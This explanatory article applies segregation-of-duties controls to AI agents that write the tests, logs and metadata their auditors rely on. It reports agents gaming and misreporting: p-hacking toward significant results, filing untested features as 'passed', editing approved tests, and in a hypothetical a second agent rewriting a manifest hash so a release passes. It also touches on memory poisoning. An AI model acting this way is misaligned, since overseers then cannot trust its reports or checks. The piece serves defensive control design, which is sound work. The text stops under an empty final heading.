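# Segregation of duties when AI agents generate the evidence their auditors inspect

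## Why the party that does the work should not control the proof of it

Segregation of duties means dividing a task among several parties so that no single one can both cause an error or fraud and conceal it. It is part of internal control, the process managers use to run an organisation efficiently, report reliable information about it and keep it within the law, according to *The Green Book*, the US Government Accountability Office's online guide to its standards for federal agencies. The practice began in accounting and later spread to computer security. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces it from financial workflows to the security controls catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, and from there to AI agents. These agents now write software, datasets and reports, and often also the logs and test results people use to judge that work.

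### The four duties

Ferroni (2022), in *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, sets out the four duties that ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, wants organisations to keep apart:

- custody, which means holding an asset and answering for its integrity
- authorization, which means approving the transactions that affect the asset
- recording, which means creating the records of those transactions
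- verification, which means checking that somebody authorized the transactions and that the records match what really came in or went out

The basic rule is that each actor performs only one duty for any given asset. A purchasing department may approve a request form and also write the order that follows, because the form and the order are different assets. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (the 2025 Green Book) separates nearly the same four responsibilities.

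*Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, warns against letting one employee take in customers' cash, write the deposit ticket, carry the money to the bank and balance the bank statement at the end of the month. Suppose customers pay $1,000 one day and this employee keeps $200, then writes a deposit ticket for $800 and deposits that amount. The ticket and the bank statement will agree at the end of the month because the employee controlled both figures. They would also agree if the employee had accidentally lost the $200 on the way and written the ticket at the bank counter.

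The handbook's remedy is to split the work among four people. Robert takes the cash and banks it. Michael checks that each day's deposit reached the bank in full and on time. Angela reconciles the bank account and may adjust the accounting records, and Beth signs checks and authorizes transfers. Only Robert handles customers' payments, and he cannot change the accounting records. If $200 of recorded receipts goes missing, Michael will find the shortfall and has no reason to hide it.

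Even with the duties split, Robert can still pocket a payment before anyone records it. To guard against this, the handbook suggests a sign telling customers to expect a receipt, which gives someone outside the office part of the record. Two employees can also collude, which is why GAO concedes that segregation of duties cannot completely prevent abuse.

The same separation applies to assets other than money. Ferroni counts any document or deliverable with economic value or information content as an asset, and uses software development as a second example. In that example, developers have a recording duty, the IT operations team has custody of the live system, and a change advisory board authorizes changes. GAO likewise wants agencies to authorize, document, test and independently review changes to their systems, and to consider giving design, testing and installation to different people.

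### What an auditor needs

An auditor examines an account that somebody else prepared and gives an opinion on whether others can rely on it. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines audit evidence as all the information the auditor uses to reach that opinion, including information that contradicts what the managers assert. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The auditor needs enough evidence, and it has to be relevant and reliable. Quantity does not make up for poor quality. Thirty deposit tickets in the handwriting of a clerk under suspicion are hardly better than one. Auditors use a great deal of material that the company produced, but they first have to test it or the controls over it.

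### Agents, harnesses and what they leave behind

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program acts on that text. The model writes the name of an action, such as running a command, and its details. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes agents this way and calls the program that runs the loop the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is then everything except the model, including the tools, the safety controls and the selection of what the model sees. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that engineers also use the word in a different sense, for a program that runs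 tests or scores models.

The artifact is what somebody asked the agent to produce, such as code, a dataset or a report. The run record is the log of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. The harness usually writes this log. When a dispute arises later, the auditor, who was not there, may have only the log to rely on. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of such records, starts from this situation.

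Verification metadata is the data about the artifact that a check relies on. It includes test results, labels, timestamps, version numbers, hashes and provenance, which is the record of who or what made the artifact and from which inputs. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the same computation gives a different string.

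In many coding workflows, the agent is like an employee who runs the whole cash office. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the typical case, in which the agent that implements a specification also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures, modifies the code and reports that the change is ready. The agent has custody of the code, keeps the records and verifies the work, and its report comes close to an authorization.

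Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that organisations can trust what colleagues report about their own work because of arrangements that software agents lack. Managers can question and sanction a person who signs off on a change. People work at a pace that reviewers can match, and they tend to admit when they are unsure. An outsider who wants to steer them has to deceive them one by one, whereas anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer the agent. The difference in admitting uncertainty could shrink as models improve, but the difference in accountability will remain until someone assigns responsibility for an agent's approvals, since the agent itself bears none.

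The accounting profession has reached a similar position in a more practical way. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the best-known internal control framework to generative AI. It advises organisations to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, and it keeps ordinary segregation of duties as a necessary foundation for the new controls.

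### Why the problem needs no dishonest agent

ISACA's definition of segregation of duties covers errors as well as fraud, and with AI agents errors deserve at least as much attention. An agent can do the work incorrectly and produce evidence that supports it without intending to mislead anyone.

The simplest way for an agent's faulty program to pass the agent's own tests is for the agent to misread the task. Sion and April explain that the agent derives both the program and its tests from its interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the program and the tests contain the same error. Suppose a shop's specification grants a discount on orders over $100, and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly $100. The code applies the discount at $100 and the test checks that it does, so the test passes no matter how many times it is run.

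An agent that reads the specification correctly can still write incomplete tests, because it covers only the cases it thought of. In an experiment by Sion and April on three services that keep data between requests, the programs were correct, but the agent's own tests missed subtle interactions. A later change could break those interactions and still pass every test.

Agents are also under pressure to make checks pass. An agent that may stop as soon as the visible tests pass can submit any program that passes them, and far more programs pass a limited set of tests than satisfy the whole specification. The agent can also change a test, which need not involve deceit. In a pilot reported in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a small model edited a test that contradicted another one and disclosed the edit in its report.

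Gunsilius and colleagues measured something similar in statistics, where the evidence is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. They gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. With an analysis fixed in advance, about 5% of such datasets would yield a significant result by chance. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Asking for a compelling finding pushes agents towards significant results, so these rates are weak evidence about neutral requests. Agents also differ. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, one model kept to the same analysis whether or not the result looked favourable. But the p-value can overstate the evidence even when an agent isn't deliberately hunting for good results. This can happen if the agent looks at the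 data, tries a few analyses and then settles on one, even if it describes that analysis accurately.

Agents sometimes also fabricate evidence outright. During the development of *Nidus* (2026), a system for AI-assisted engineering, an agent filed evidence for features it had never tested, giving their status as "passed" and naming a governance audit as the witness. The paper attributes such behaviour to agents that optimize for speed. Whether the agent lied in the human sense matters little to the design of the control. The agent could write to the field that the check relied on, so an agent that had merely confused two features could have filed the same entry.

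### A payment service and its manifest

In a hypothetical example, a company's payment service has a suite of 240 approved tests. Before each release, an automatic check computes the suite's hash and compares it with the one in a manifest, a file that lists the release's approved components. The manifest holds the hash of the suite as the company approved it. This hash is an expected value, meaning a value for comparison that is fixed before the check.

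An agent assigned to change the payment service rewrites part of the code and edits 3 of the 240 tests, after which all 240 pass. The release check fails because the hash of the edited test suite no longer matches the one in the manifest. A second agent, whose job is to clear failures that hold up releases, concludes that the manifest is out of date. It recomputes the hash from the edited suite and writes the new value into the manifest, and the check passes when it runs again.

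Both agents may have acted in good faith. The three edits may even be correct, since a change to a service can make old tests obsolete.

The agents did different kinds of work, however. Producing an artifact means making or changing the thing people will use. Annotating it means adding metadata, such as a label or a test result, and repairing metadata means correcting an existing entry. Annotation and repair don't change the artifact, but they change what a check will find. The second agent changed none of the payment service's code, but its edit still determined whether the service could be released.

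A file's use determines which side of this line it falls on. If somebody asks an agent to write a test suite, the suite is the artifact. Once the company has approved the suite and relies on it to judge the payment service, the suite is part of the means of verification, even though it is code and may sit in the same folder as the service. The first agent had therefore crossed the line three times before the second one started work.

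*Segregation of Duties (SOD)*, a page by the University of Northern Iowa's internal auditors, gives the general premise that nobody should both have access to assets and maintain the records that account for them. In the Washington example, Angela may adjust the books because she never handles the cash. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies this premise to a company staffed by agents. It puts logging and evidence under a different executive agent from the one that runs operations, so that the agents being observed do not have sole control of the evidence about them.

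Sion and April have a related principle, "verify, do not repair", because a verifier that fixes the program becomes a second builder with a builder's incentives. They are referring to repairs to the program. Repairing the metadata is a different hazard, because it can make a check pass while leaving any defect in the program unfixed.

Manifests fall out of date and people mistype labels, so a company cannot ban all such repairs and must give someone the right to make them. For the payment service, the company must determine whether the first agent should have had write access to the approved tests, whether the second should have had write access to the manifest, and who had to approve each edit before it took effect.

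## Deciding which agent may write, correct, check and approve each record

The payment company can adapt a five-step procedure from Ferroni's 2022 guide to decide who may edit the approved tests and the manifest, and who must accept each edit. The steps are standard: name the actors, list their activities, classify each activity as one of the four duties, mark the incompatible pairs in a matrix, and remedy the conflicts. That order suits an office, where everybody knows who the actors are. With agents, starting from the records is safer, because a company can launch a new agent in seconds, while the files that a release check reads change slowly.

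### Listing the records

The inventory needs one line for every record that a check relies on, naming the record's writer, everyone else who can change it and everyone who relies on it. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, publish much of this information for their own system, an Amazon harness that keeps all of an agent's state in the version control system Git. The agent writes its own work and its own copy of its standing instructions. Only the harness writes the log and the ledger of which agents exist. A human or a parent agent writes the agent's permissions, and only a human writes the store of approved Makefiles, which are files that control how a program is built.

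For the payment service, suppose that both agents run under one service account (a login meant for programs) and that this account can write to the whole code repository, where the company also keeps its run records. The inventory might look like this:

| Record | Writer | Who else can change it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved test suite | Test owner, an engineer | Both agents | Test runner, release check |
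| Test settings, which select the tests to run | Test owner | Both agents | Test runner |
| Manifest | Release manager | Both agents | Release check |
| Test results | Test runner | Both agents | Release check, release manager |
| Run records | Harness | Both agents | Investigators |
| Release approvals | Release manager | Administrator | Deployment program |
| Access list | Administrator | Nobody | Everyone who relies on any other line |

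The company probably intended the second column and never looked at the third. The test settings are easy to forget because no check compares them with anything. If the company protected only the tests and the manifest, an agent could change the settings to switch off the three tests its code fails, and the hash of the suite would still match.

### The matrix of incompatible duties

Ferroni (2016) explains in *Implementing Segregation of Duties* that only half of a duties matrix needs to be filled in, because if custody conflicts with authorization, authorization also conflicts with custody. Evidence generated by agents needs a finer division than his four duties, with separate entries for annotation, repair and granting access. In the matrix below, "yes" means that one party may hold both duties for the same artifact.

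| | Record | Annotate | Repair | Verify | Approve | Grant access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Produce** | if others reconcile | if others recheck | no | no | no | no |
| **Record** | | yes | no | no | no | no |
| **Annotate** | | | if others approve | own results only | no | no |
| **Repair** | | | | no | no | no |
| **Verify** | | | | | yes | no |
| **Approve** | | | | | | no |

The reasons for the forbidden pairs are:

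- **Produce and repair.** A producer whose work fails a check could change the expected value and leave the work as it is.
- **Produce and verify.** A misreading of the task would go into both the work and the test, as with the $100 discount.
- **Produce and approve.** Nobody else would have to accept the work.
- **Record and repair.** The party that writes the log could correct an entry elsewhere and leave the correction out of the log.
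- **Record and verify.** A verifier could run a test five times and log only the run that passed.
- **Record and approve.** An approver could backdate an approval, or log one for a release it never looked at.
- **Annotate and approve.** An approver who may wave through "low risk" changes could write that label itself.
- **Repair and verify.** A verifier could adjust the expected value until the test passes.
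- **Repair and approve.** A correction would take effect on one party's word.
- **Grant access and anything else.** The holder could give itself whichever duty it lacks, or open a second account that has it.

One agent can safely combine some duties under certain conditions. A producer may fill in a version number if the verifier recomputes the values the check uses. An annotator who mistypes a label may propose the correction if someone else has to accept it. A verifier has to record its result, which is an annotation, but it should not write the labels it checks. The same agent can verify and approve a record because, as Ferroni notes, organisations often delegate both duties to the same authority.

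He also warns against false alarms. When an accountant checks an invoice before passing it on, the apparent conflict between the two duties is purely formal. Similarly, an agent may test its own code before submitting it, provided nobody later treats those results as the verification.

In the payment service, the first agent wrote code and also changed how it was verified, so it combined production with repair. The second agent corrected an expected value without anyone else having to accept the correction, so it combined repair with approval. The company can let the first agent write code but only propose changes to tests, which the test owner accepts or rejects. The second agent can propose a manifest entry, which the release manager accepts. The test runner needs its own account, and the agents lose write access to its results, the settings and the run records.

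The release manager also needs to know exactly what they are accepting. In L3M, a human's approval of a Makefile is a hash of the bytes they read, so any later edit invalidates the approval. The payment company's manifest worked the same way until the second agent renewed the approval on the company's behalf.

### When a producer may keep its own log

Auditors disagree about the first cell of the matrix. The textbook model keeps custody and recording apart. Kobelsky (2014), in *A conceptual model for segregation of duties*, puts them together. His model has six sets of duties:

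1. custody of assets and recording
2. primary authorization
3. secondary authorization
4. granting access to the computer system
5. primary authorization of those grants
6. secondary authorization of those grants

The first three duties apply to manual work and the other three to computer-supported work. Kobelsky divides the six among at least five people, though a smaller staff can achieve part of the benefit. Primary segregation, as he calls it, makes errors detectable and takes two people for manual work and three for computer-supported work. Secondary segregation helps an organisation keep its controls at a consistent level over time and takes three people for manual work and five for computer-supported work.

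An earlier conference version, *A Conceptual Model for Segregation of Duties*, places reconciliation (checking one record against another) alongside primary authorization and apart from custody and recording. The secondary authorizer then reconciles the primary authorizer's records.

Ferroni's reasons for grouping custody with recording are that businesses already do it, that it is cheaper, and that separation is sometimes impossible because making the entry triggers the payment. A clerk who takes cash and types the amount into a computer, for example, is already doing both. He considers the arrangement effective as long as somebody independent authorizes or verifies the work. On this view, the employee in the Washington example could have handled the cash and written the deposit ticket, but should not also have balanced the bank statement.

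An agent may keep its own log if another party reconciles the log with a record the agent cannot write, such as a payment processor's list of the calls it received. The reconciliation will miss any action that left no trace elsewhere, just as a person checking the books would miss a payment that a colleague pocketed before recording it.

The argument from cost is also much weaker for agents. An office may have to pay another salary to separate custody from recording, whereas a harness can write the log almost for free, as it does in L3M. Designers should therefore default to the stricter textbook rule and use Kobelsky's grouping where an agent's tools leave no alternative.

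### The Clark–Wilson rules

A matrix on paper does not stop an agent with write access from entering a new hash in the manifest. To prevent such direct edits, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) proposes that users change important data only through approved programs, and that the system control who may run each program on which data.

The Clark-Wilson model rests on two practices of commercial bookkeeping, the well-formed transaction and the separation of duty. Nash and Poland summarise the purpose of the second in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990). A system cannot normally check that its data match the real objects they represent, so a business splits each operation into parts and has a different person carry out each one.

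| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | In the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data whose integrity the rules protect | Approved tests, settings, manifest, results, approvals |
| Unconstrained data item | Any other data, such as outside input | Whatever a model writes, until a procedure accepts it |
| Transformation procedure | A program that may change constrained items | The program that updates the manifest |
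| Integrity verification procedure | A program that confirms that constrained items are valid | A nightly program that recomputes every hash and looks up its approval |
| Log | An append-only constrained item | The history of every manifest update |

Applied to the manifest, the rules work as follows.

1. The company runs the integrity verification procedure to confirm that the manifest, the tests and the approvals are in a valid state.
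2. A certifier examines the update program, confirms that it always takes valid data to valid data, and specifies which items it may touch.
3. The system blocks every other way of changing those items. The second agent would have had to call the update program, which would have looked for an approval of the three test edits and refused to continue without one.
4. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data, and the certifier confirms that the list separates the duties.
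5. The system authenticates every user who tries to run a transformation procedure.
6. Each procedure writes enough detail to the log for somebody to work out later what it did.
7. A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must either turn it into a valid constrained item or reject it.
8. Only the certifier may change the list of who may run a program and on what, and the certifier may not run that program.

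The last rule covers granting access as well as certification. Someone who could both certify and run the update program could certify a version that doesn't look for an approval, then use it to release their own code.

This rule is harder to apply when agents write their own tools. In L3M, an agent can turn a repeated series of steps into a program and then run it as a tool. The harness checks the program automatically, so the agent does not certify it, and holds it to the permissions the agent already has. That check limits what the program can reach, but it does not establish that the program turns one valid manifest into another. A company that lets agents write transformation procedures still needs somebody to certify that those procedures keep manifests valid.

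### A device that broke the rules

Nash and Poland argue that real businesses can separate duties soundly without satisfying the model. Their example is the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to protect payment instructions. A clerk typed in an instruction, and two authorizing officers, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, checked it on the screen and approved it. The device then computed an eight-digit code from the instruction, which the receiving bank used to confirm that nobody had altered the message. Each morning the managers chose one or two active officers per team, which made collusion hard to plan. The device kept a full audit trail, and opening the case erased its memory, including the keys.

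Several thousand of these devices were in use, and internal and external auditors widely accepted them. But the clerk never had to log in, which violates the rule that the system authenticate every user. The banks accepted this because they held the officers, not the clerk, responsible for the accuracy of what the clerk typed.

Acceptance by auditors is only moderate evidence, since Nash and Poland report no figures on fraud or losses. Their explanation is still persuasive for a payment instruction, because an officer can read its few fields in full. An agent pipeline could also leave the producer unidentified if the verifier checks the whole artifact from scratch. Few reviewers can do that for a change of several thousand lines, so most rely on knowing which agent wrote the code and which tests it ran. They need authenticated records to know this.

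### Fixed roles and roles that depend on the item

Static separation gives each party a fixed role. In Nash and Poland's example of a purchasing department, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment, and nobody does another group's job. Real offices are more flexible. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will help enter a backlog of invoices, but will not verify an invoice that they entered.

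This is dynamic separation, in which a party may hold different roles on different items but never two on the same one. Nash and Poland's version allows a user *u* to perform a transaction of type *t* on an item *x* if two conditions hold:

- *t* is among the types of transaction that *u* may perform on *x*
- *u* has not performed any other transaction on *x*

If A(u, x) is the set of types that *u* may perform on *x*, and H(x) is the set of pairs of user and type already carried out on *x*, the rule is:

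allow(u, t, x) if and only if t ∈ A(u, x) and, for every t′ ≠ t, (u, t′) ∉ H(x)

With the matrix above, t′ would range only over the duties that conflict with t.

If a permission system looks only at roles and lets officers both enter and verify invoices, it cannot stop one officer from doing both to the same invoice. Nash and Poland solve this by attaching a label to each item, with one space for every type of transaction. Each space holds "not permitted", "not yet executed" or the identity of the user who performed the transaction. The system checks the label before each step. If somebody changes the data, the system resets the steps that the change has invalidated, so a verified invoice with a new price needs verifying again.

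They also allow an exception for lunch breaks. If the only supervisor present has already verified an invoice, a colleague may redo the verification and take responsibility for it so that the supervisor can authorize payment. Without an exception like this, they say, people borrow each other's passwords. Agents have little need for it, because a company can start another agent. It would also be easy to abuse, since the new agent could sign off on a step again without examining anything.

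*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which documents AI agents may rely on, using both static and dynamic separation of duties. Editors can write documents but never approve them, which is static separation. Reviewers can do both, but they cannot move a version they wrote from draft to published, which is dynamic separation. The system enforces these rules in the interface that every program must use to change a document's status, so a faulty or modified client program cannot bypass them.

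The protection applies only in "governed" mode. By default, a new document becomes available to agents as soon as its author creates it. Changing one line in the settings switches between the modes, so an inventory should list who can edit that line. The rule also compares the approver only with the author of the version being approved. Suppose agent A writes version 3 of a policy and agent B corrects a comma to make version 4. As Sulpovar and colleagues state the rule, A may publish version 4, although A wrote almost every word of it. A label naming everyone who contributed to the current text would prevent this.

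Separation of duties can also depend on scope. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) forbids one person from being both policy engineer and policy auditor over the same scope, but lets them hold both roles over scopes that do not overlap, provided they declare it.

Static separation is usually the better choice for agents because an auditor can confirm it by reading the access list before anything runs. Dynamic separation depends on an accurate history of every item. Its main advantage is flexibility, which matters most where staff are scarce. It remains useful for human reviewers and for agents that review each other's work.

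### What makes two agents different parties

These rules compare identities, so they fail when one party has two. The maker of the RGL250 suggested that a manager in a small branch could also act as an authorizing officer if given two identities on the device. Nash and Poland infer that some security authorities must have accepted this because they believed that, with adequate external controls, nobody in such a small office could hide an improper switch between the two roles. An agent has no colleagues nearby to notice such a switch, and a program can create user accounts far faster than a bank manager can.

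Two agents count as different parties only if neither can act in the other's name or change the other's instructions or permissions. Three kinds of sharing break this condition.

Two agents that share credentials, such as a password or access key, can each submit work as the other, and the log does not show which one did. ContextNest has this weakness because Sulpovar and colleagues rely on other systems to prevent impersonation. An agent that could use a reviewer's login could publish its own documents.

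Agents that share a service account have the same permissions, because a prompt can influence what a model tries to do but not what its account allows. The payment company may have told its first agent to write code and its second to clear failed releases, but either could edit both the tests and the manifest. L3M therefore issues each agent its own permissions as tokens, which the agent's tools need in order to act. An agent can pass permissions to its children but never to itself. Eisenach and colleagues wrote the system in a proof checker and used it to prove that an agent cannot give itself permissions through any grant record it can write. The proof does not cover forged tokens, which the software's build process is meant to prevent.

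Agents that share memory can give each other instructions. If the coding agent writes "the test owner has approved these edits" in a shared notes file, a verifier that reads the file may accept this as true. L3M lets several agents start from the same standing instructions, but each agent can edit only its own copy, and only a human can publish changes to the shared original.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies Clark and Wilson's separation of duty to agents' stored memories. A memory gains more authority only when at least two independent parties corroborate it. Parties count as independent if they use distinct authenticated channels or belong to separately administered domains. Ten copies of an agent on the same channel therefore count as one party, which prevents a Sybil attack, where one party poses as many.

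Under this test, the payment company's two agents were one party. Giving each its own account, credentials and notes would make them two parties in the matrix. They could still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model, and an agent that chose or configured the other could still control it.

### Where the evidence function belongs

Separate accounts give little protection if the manager of the coding agents also controls the log server and its keys. Ferroni distinguishes separation between individuals, between organisational units and between companies, and suggests using the wider levels to check the narrower ones.

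*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* applies separation between units to a company of agents. Three branches report to a chief executive agent:

- An operations executive runs the agents that do the work.
- A security or risk executive runs the evidence function. Its staff are a logger, a "historian" that labels the important events, a supervisor that looks for missing records, a controller that checks and hashes the records, and a service that publishes the hashes outside the company.
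- An audit agent assesses the records against the company's policies, and can also report to humans where necessary.

Brömme's proposed chart leaves binding decisions to human officers. Nobody has yet tested it in operation, and Brömme warns that a compromised or misconfigured audit agent could still issue a properly signed finding that misrepresents the evidence if its findings pass through the systems it audits. He therefore wants the audit agent to have separate signing keys and its own route for capturing evidence, and he wants people to periodically compare samples of its findings with the underlying records.

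The AAM/5C model also has internal auditors periodically verify that incompatible roles are actually held by different people. At the payment company, such an auditor would look up which account each agent uses and find that both use the same one.

A small team can approximate the chart without executives. Brömme suggests independent maintainers, separate keys, outside audit services or observers with read-only access. The payment company could start by sending the harness's logs to storage that the security team owns and neither agent can write to.

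## What a record written by the audited agent can and cannot prove

If the payment company's logs go to storage that neither agent can write to, they are protected once they arrive. But the harness still writes the logs, and an auditor would be examining the harness too. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with invoices, ledgers and reports produced by the company they are auditing. The PCAOB's evidence standard, AS 1105, sets out their rules for such material.

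### How auditors grade evidence

AS 1105 gives four general rules about reliability, which carry over to agents fairly directly:

| Evidence is more reliable when | In the payment service |
|---|---|
| it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company | The payment processor's list of the calls it received, rather than the harness's log of those calls |
| the company has effective controls over it | Test results that only the test runner can write, rather than results that both agents can edit |
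| the auditor obtains it directly | The auditor's own run of the 240 tests, rather than a report that they passed |
| it is an original document | The run record, rather than an agent's summary of it |

The source must be independent and also have a record of what the auditor is checking. A payment processor's records show which calls arrived, but not whether anyone at the company approved them.

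Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher, and less corroboration when the evidence is good, but more of the same poor evidence doesn't help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has misread the specification, and that a program built on the misreading passes every test the agent writes, as with the $100 discount. A correct program passes those tests too, so the chance of a misreading is still 10% after a thousand passes.

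Now suppose that an engineer who has read the specification separately writes a test that catches the misreading half the time. If the program passes this one, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of a misreading:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5%

One test from a separate reading has done more than a thousand from the agent.

### Testing company information, and asking about it

AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether company information is accurate and complete, or to test the controls over its accuracy and completeness, and to judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. A test result of "240 passed" is not detailed enough if it doesn't identify the version of the test suite that ran.

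An auditor of the payment service could test the information itself by recomputing the hashes and rerunning the tests, which accountants call recalculation and reperformance. The auditor could test the controls by logging in with an agent's account and trying to change a stored result. Testing controls takes less work when there are thousands of records, but it is indirect, and a control that works today may not have worked last month.

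A record's completeness is harder to prove than its accuracy. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) gives the example of an auditor who checks a company's equipment purchases by picking items from a list the company supplied. Unless the auditor has tested that the list is complete, errors may go unnoticed. Similarly, someone who checks a sample of twenty tool calls from a run record will not find a call that the harness failed to log.

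Auditors also question people, which they call inquiry. Under AS 1105, they can never rely on the answers of company staff alone to reduce the audit risk on an important assertion to an acceptable level or to conclude that a control works. When asked, staff are likely to repeat an honest mistake, and those who committed fraud have a reason to lie.

An agent's explanation of its own work is best treated as an answer to an inquiry. Such explanations include the summary at the end of a run, the message attached to a code change, and the reply to someone who asks whether the agent ran the tests. When the agent in the Nidus project filed untested features as "passed", it was in effect answering an inquiry, and the danger was that someone would mistake the answer for a test result.

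An agent's explanation can still help the auditor decide what to inspect. If the first agent in the payment service says it edited three tests because the specification had changed, the auditor knows which tests to read and which document to look for. The auditor then has to base the conclusion on the tests and the document, because asking the agent again, or asking another copy of it, only produces another explanation.

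### How often auditors fall short

Professional auditors know these rules and still break them fairly often. According to the PCAOB's staff report, about 17% of the comment forms that PCAOB inspectors issued in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of such data, or of the controls over it. The figure also covers data from outside firms that process transactions for the company. Inspectors send a comment form, which is a written notice of a potential deficiency, if they still believe there is a deficiency after discussing it with the audit firm, according to the PCAOB's description of its inspection procedures. The firm may reply, and not every form leads to a published finding.

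The regulator's April 2024 news release gives the same 17% as a share of the audits inspected. This differs from a share of comment forms, because one audit can draw several forms or none. The staff report is more detailed and defines its terms, so the share of comment forms is the safer reading.

The problem persisted two years later. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists reliance on data or reports among its criticisms of firms' quality control. Some auditors had looked for fraud by picking journal entries from a list without sufficiently testing whether the list was complete.

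Inspection results for audits in general have since improved. Inspectors found deficiencies serious enough to undermine the audit opinion in 23% of the audits they reviewed in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, as Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. These figures cover deficiencies of every kind, with no separate figure for those involving company data. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calls the improvement at the largest firms astonishing, and the PCAOB's chairman says the regulator is still working out what caused it.

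If trained auditors who expect an inspection skip this step, a hurried engineer reviewing an agent's change probably will too. A company should build the test of the evidence into the release process instead of relying on a reviewer to remember it.

### What hash chains and signatures protect

Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain, in which the code stored with each entry depends on the entry before it. If eᵢ is the text of entry *i* and H is a hash function, the stored code is:

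hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the fifth entry of a ten-entry log reads "237 of 240 tests passed" and someone changes 237 to 240. The hash of the new text no longer matches the code stored with the entry. But anyone can compute a hash, so the editor can replace that code and the five after it, and the chain will look sound again. There are three common ways to prevent this:

- **A keyed hash.** Computing the code requires a secret key, so an editor without the key cannot repair the chain. Anyone who checks the chain needs the same key, and could therefore forge entries.
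- **A signature.** The writer signs with a private key, and others check the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce new signatures.
- **A checkpoint.** An outside party keeps a copy of the latest code. Rewriting any earlier entry changes every code after it, so the rewritten chain will not match the copy.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a keyed chain. In this system, some halts of an agent end only when a person signs a decision, and the log stores the signed decisions. Fernandez built logs of ten entries and altered them in five ways, 100 times each:

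1. changing a value in a middle entry
2. deleting the middle entry
3. swapping the first two entries
4. replacing an entry's code with random characters
5. forging the first entry's code and copying the forgery into the second entry, so that the two appeared to join up

The check caught all 500 alterations. This is the mathematically expected result when the editor lacks the key, so the test mainly confirms that Fernandez implemented the chain correctly. None of the trials used the key, and none removed entries from the end. If someone removes the last three of ten entries, the remaining seven still fit together, and nothing in the chain shows that there were ever more.

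The trials also all started from a finished log, so they concern integrity, which means that entries have not changed since they were written. A chain cannot show completeness, which means that the log includes everything that happened, because a program cannot hash an entry that nobody wrote. A chain also does not make entries true. If the harness records 240 passes when there were 237, the chain will protect the false number. Signatures have the same limit. Fernandez points out that someone with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and the signature will verify.

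| What happens | Does a keyed chain expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone without the key edits, deletes or reorders earlier entries | Yes |
| Someone without the key removes entries from the end | Only if an outside checkpoint covers the missing entries |
| The holder of the key rewrites the log | Only if an outside checkpoint covers the original entries |
| The harness never writes an entry | No |
| The harness writes a false entry | No |

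The bottom two rows matter most when the audited agent or its harness writes the log. In the *Hearsay* study, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of the 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

### Claims that an auditor can check

Companies make sweeping statements about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what is needed to check such a statement. Its approach comes from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner agrees to examine a statement only if there are suitable criteria for judging it and the necessary evidence can be obtained.

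Their definition requires a claim to specify four things before anyone looks at the records. Their running example is a firm with an agent that summarises documents in a folder and emails them:

| An auditable claim specifies | In the example |
|---|---|
| The policy and its version | Policy P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
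| The actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| The required records, obtainable from named writers | The agent's log; the log of grants, from the firm's authorization server; the log of deliveries, from the mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass |
| The decision rule | The three verdicts below |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents at once. "Our agent is safe" fails the definition because it specifies none of the four things the definition requires. Fixing all four in advance also stops a company from finding an awkward email and then deciding the claim never covered it.

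For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it has to be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions conforms.
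- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

### The March emails

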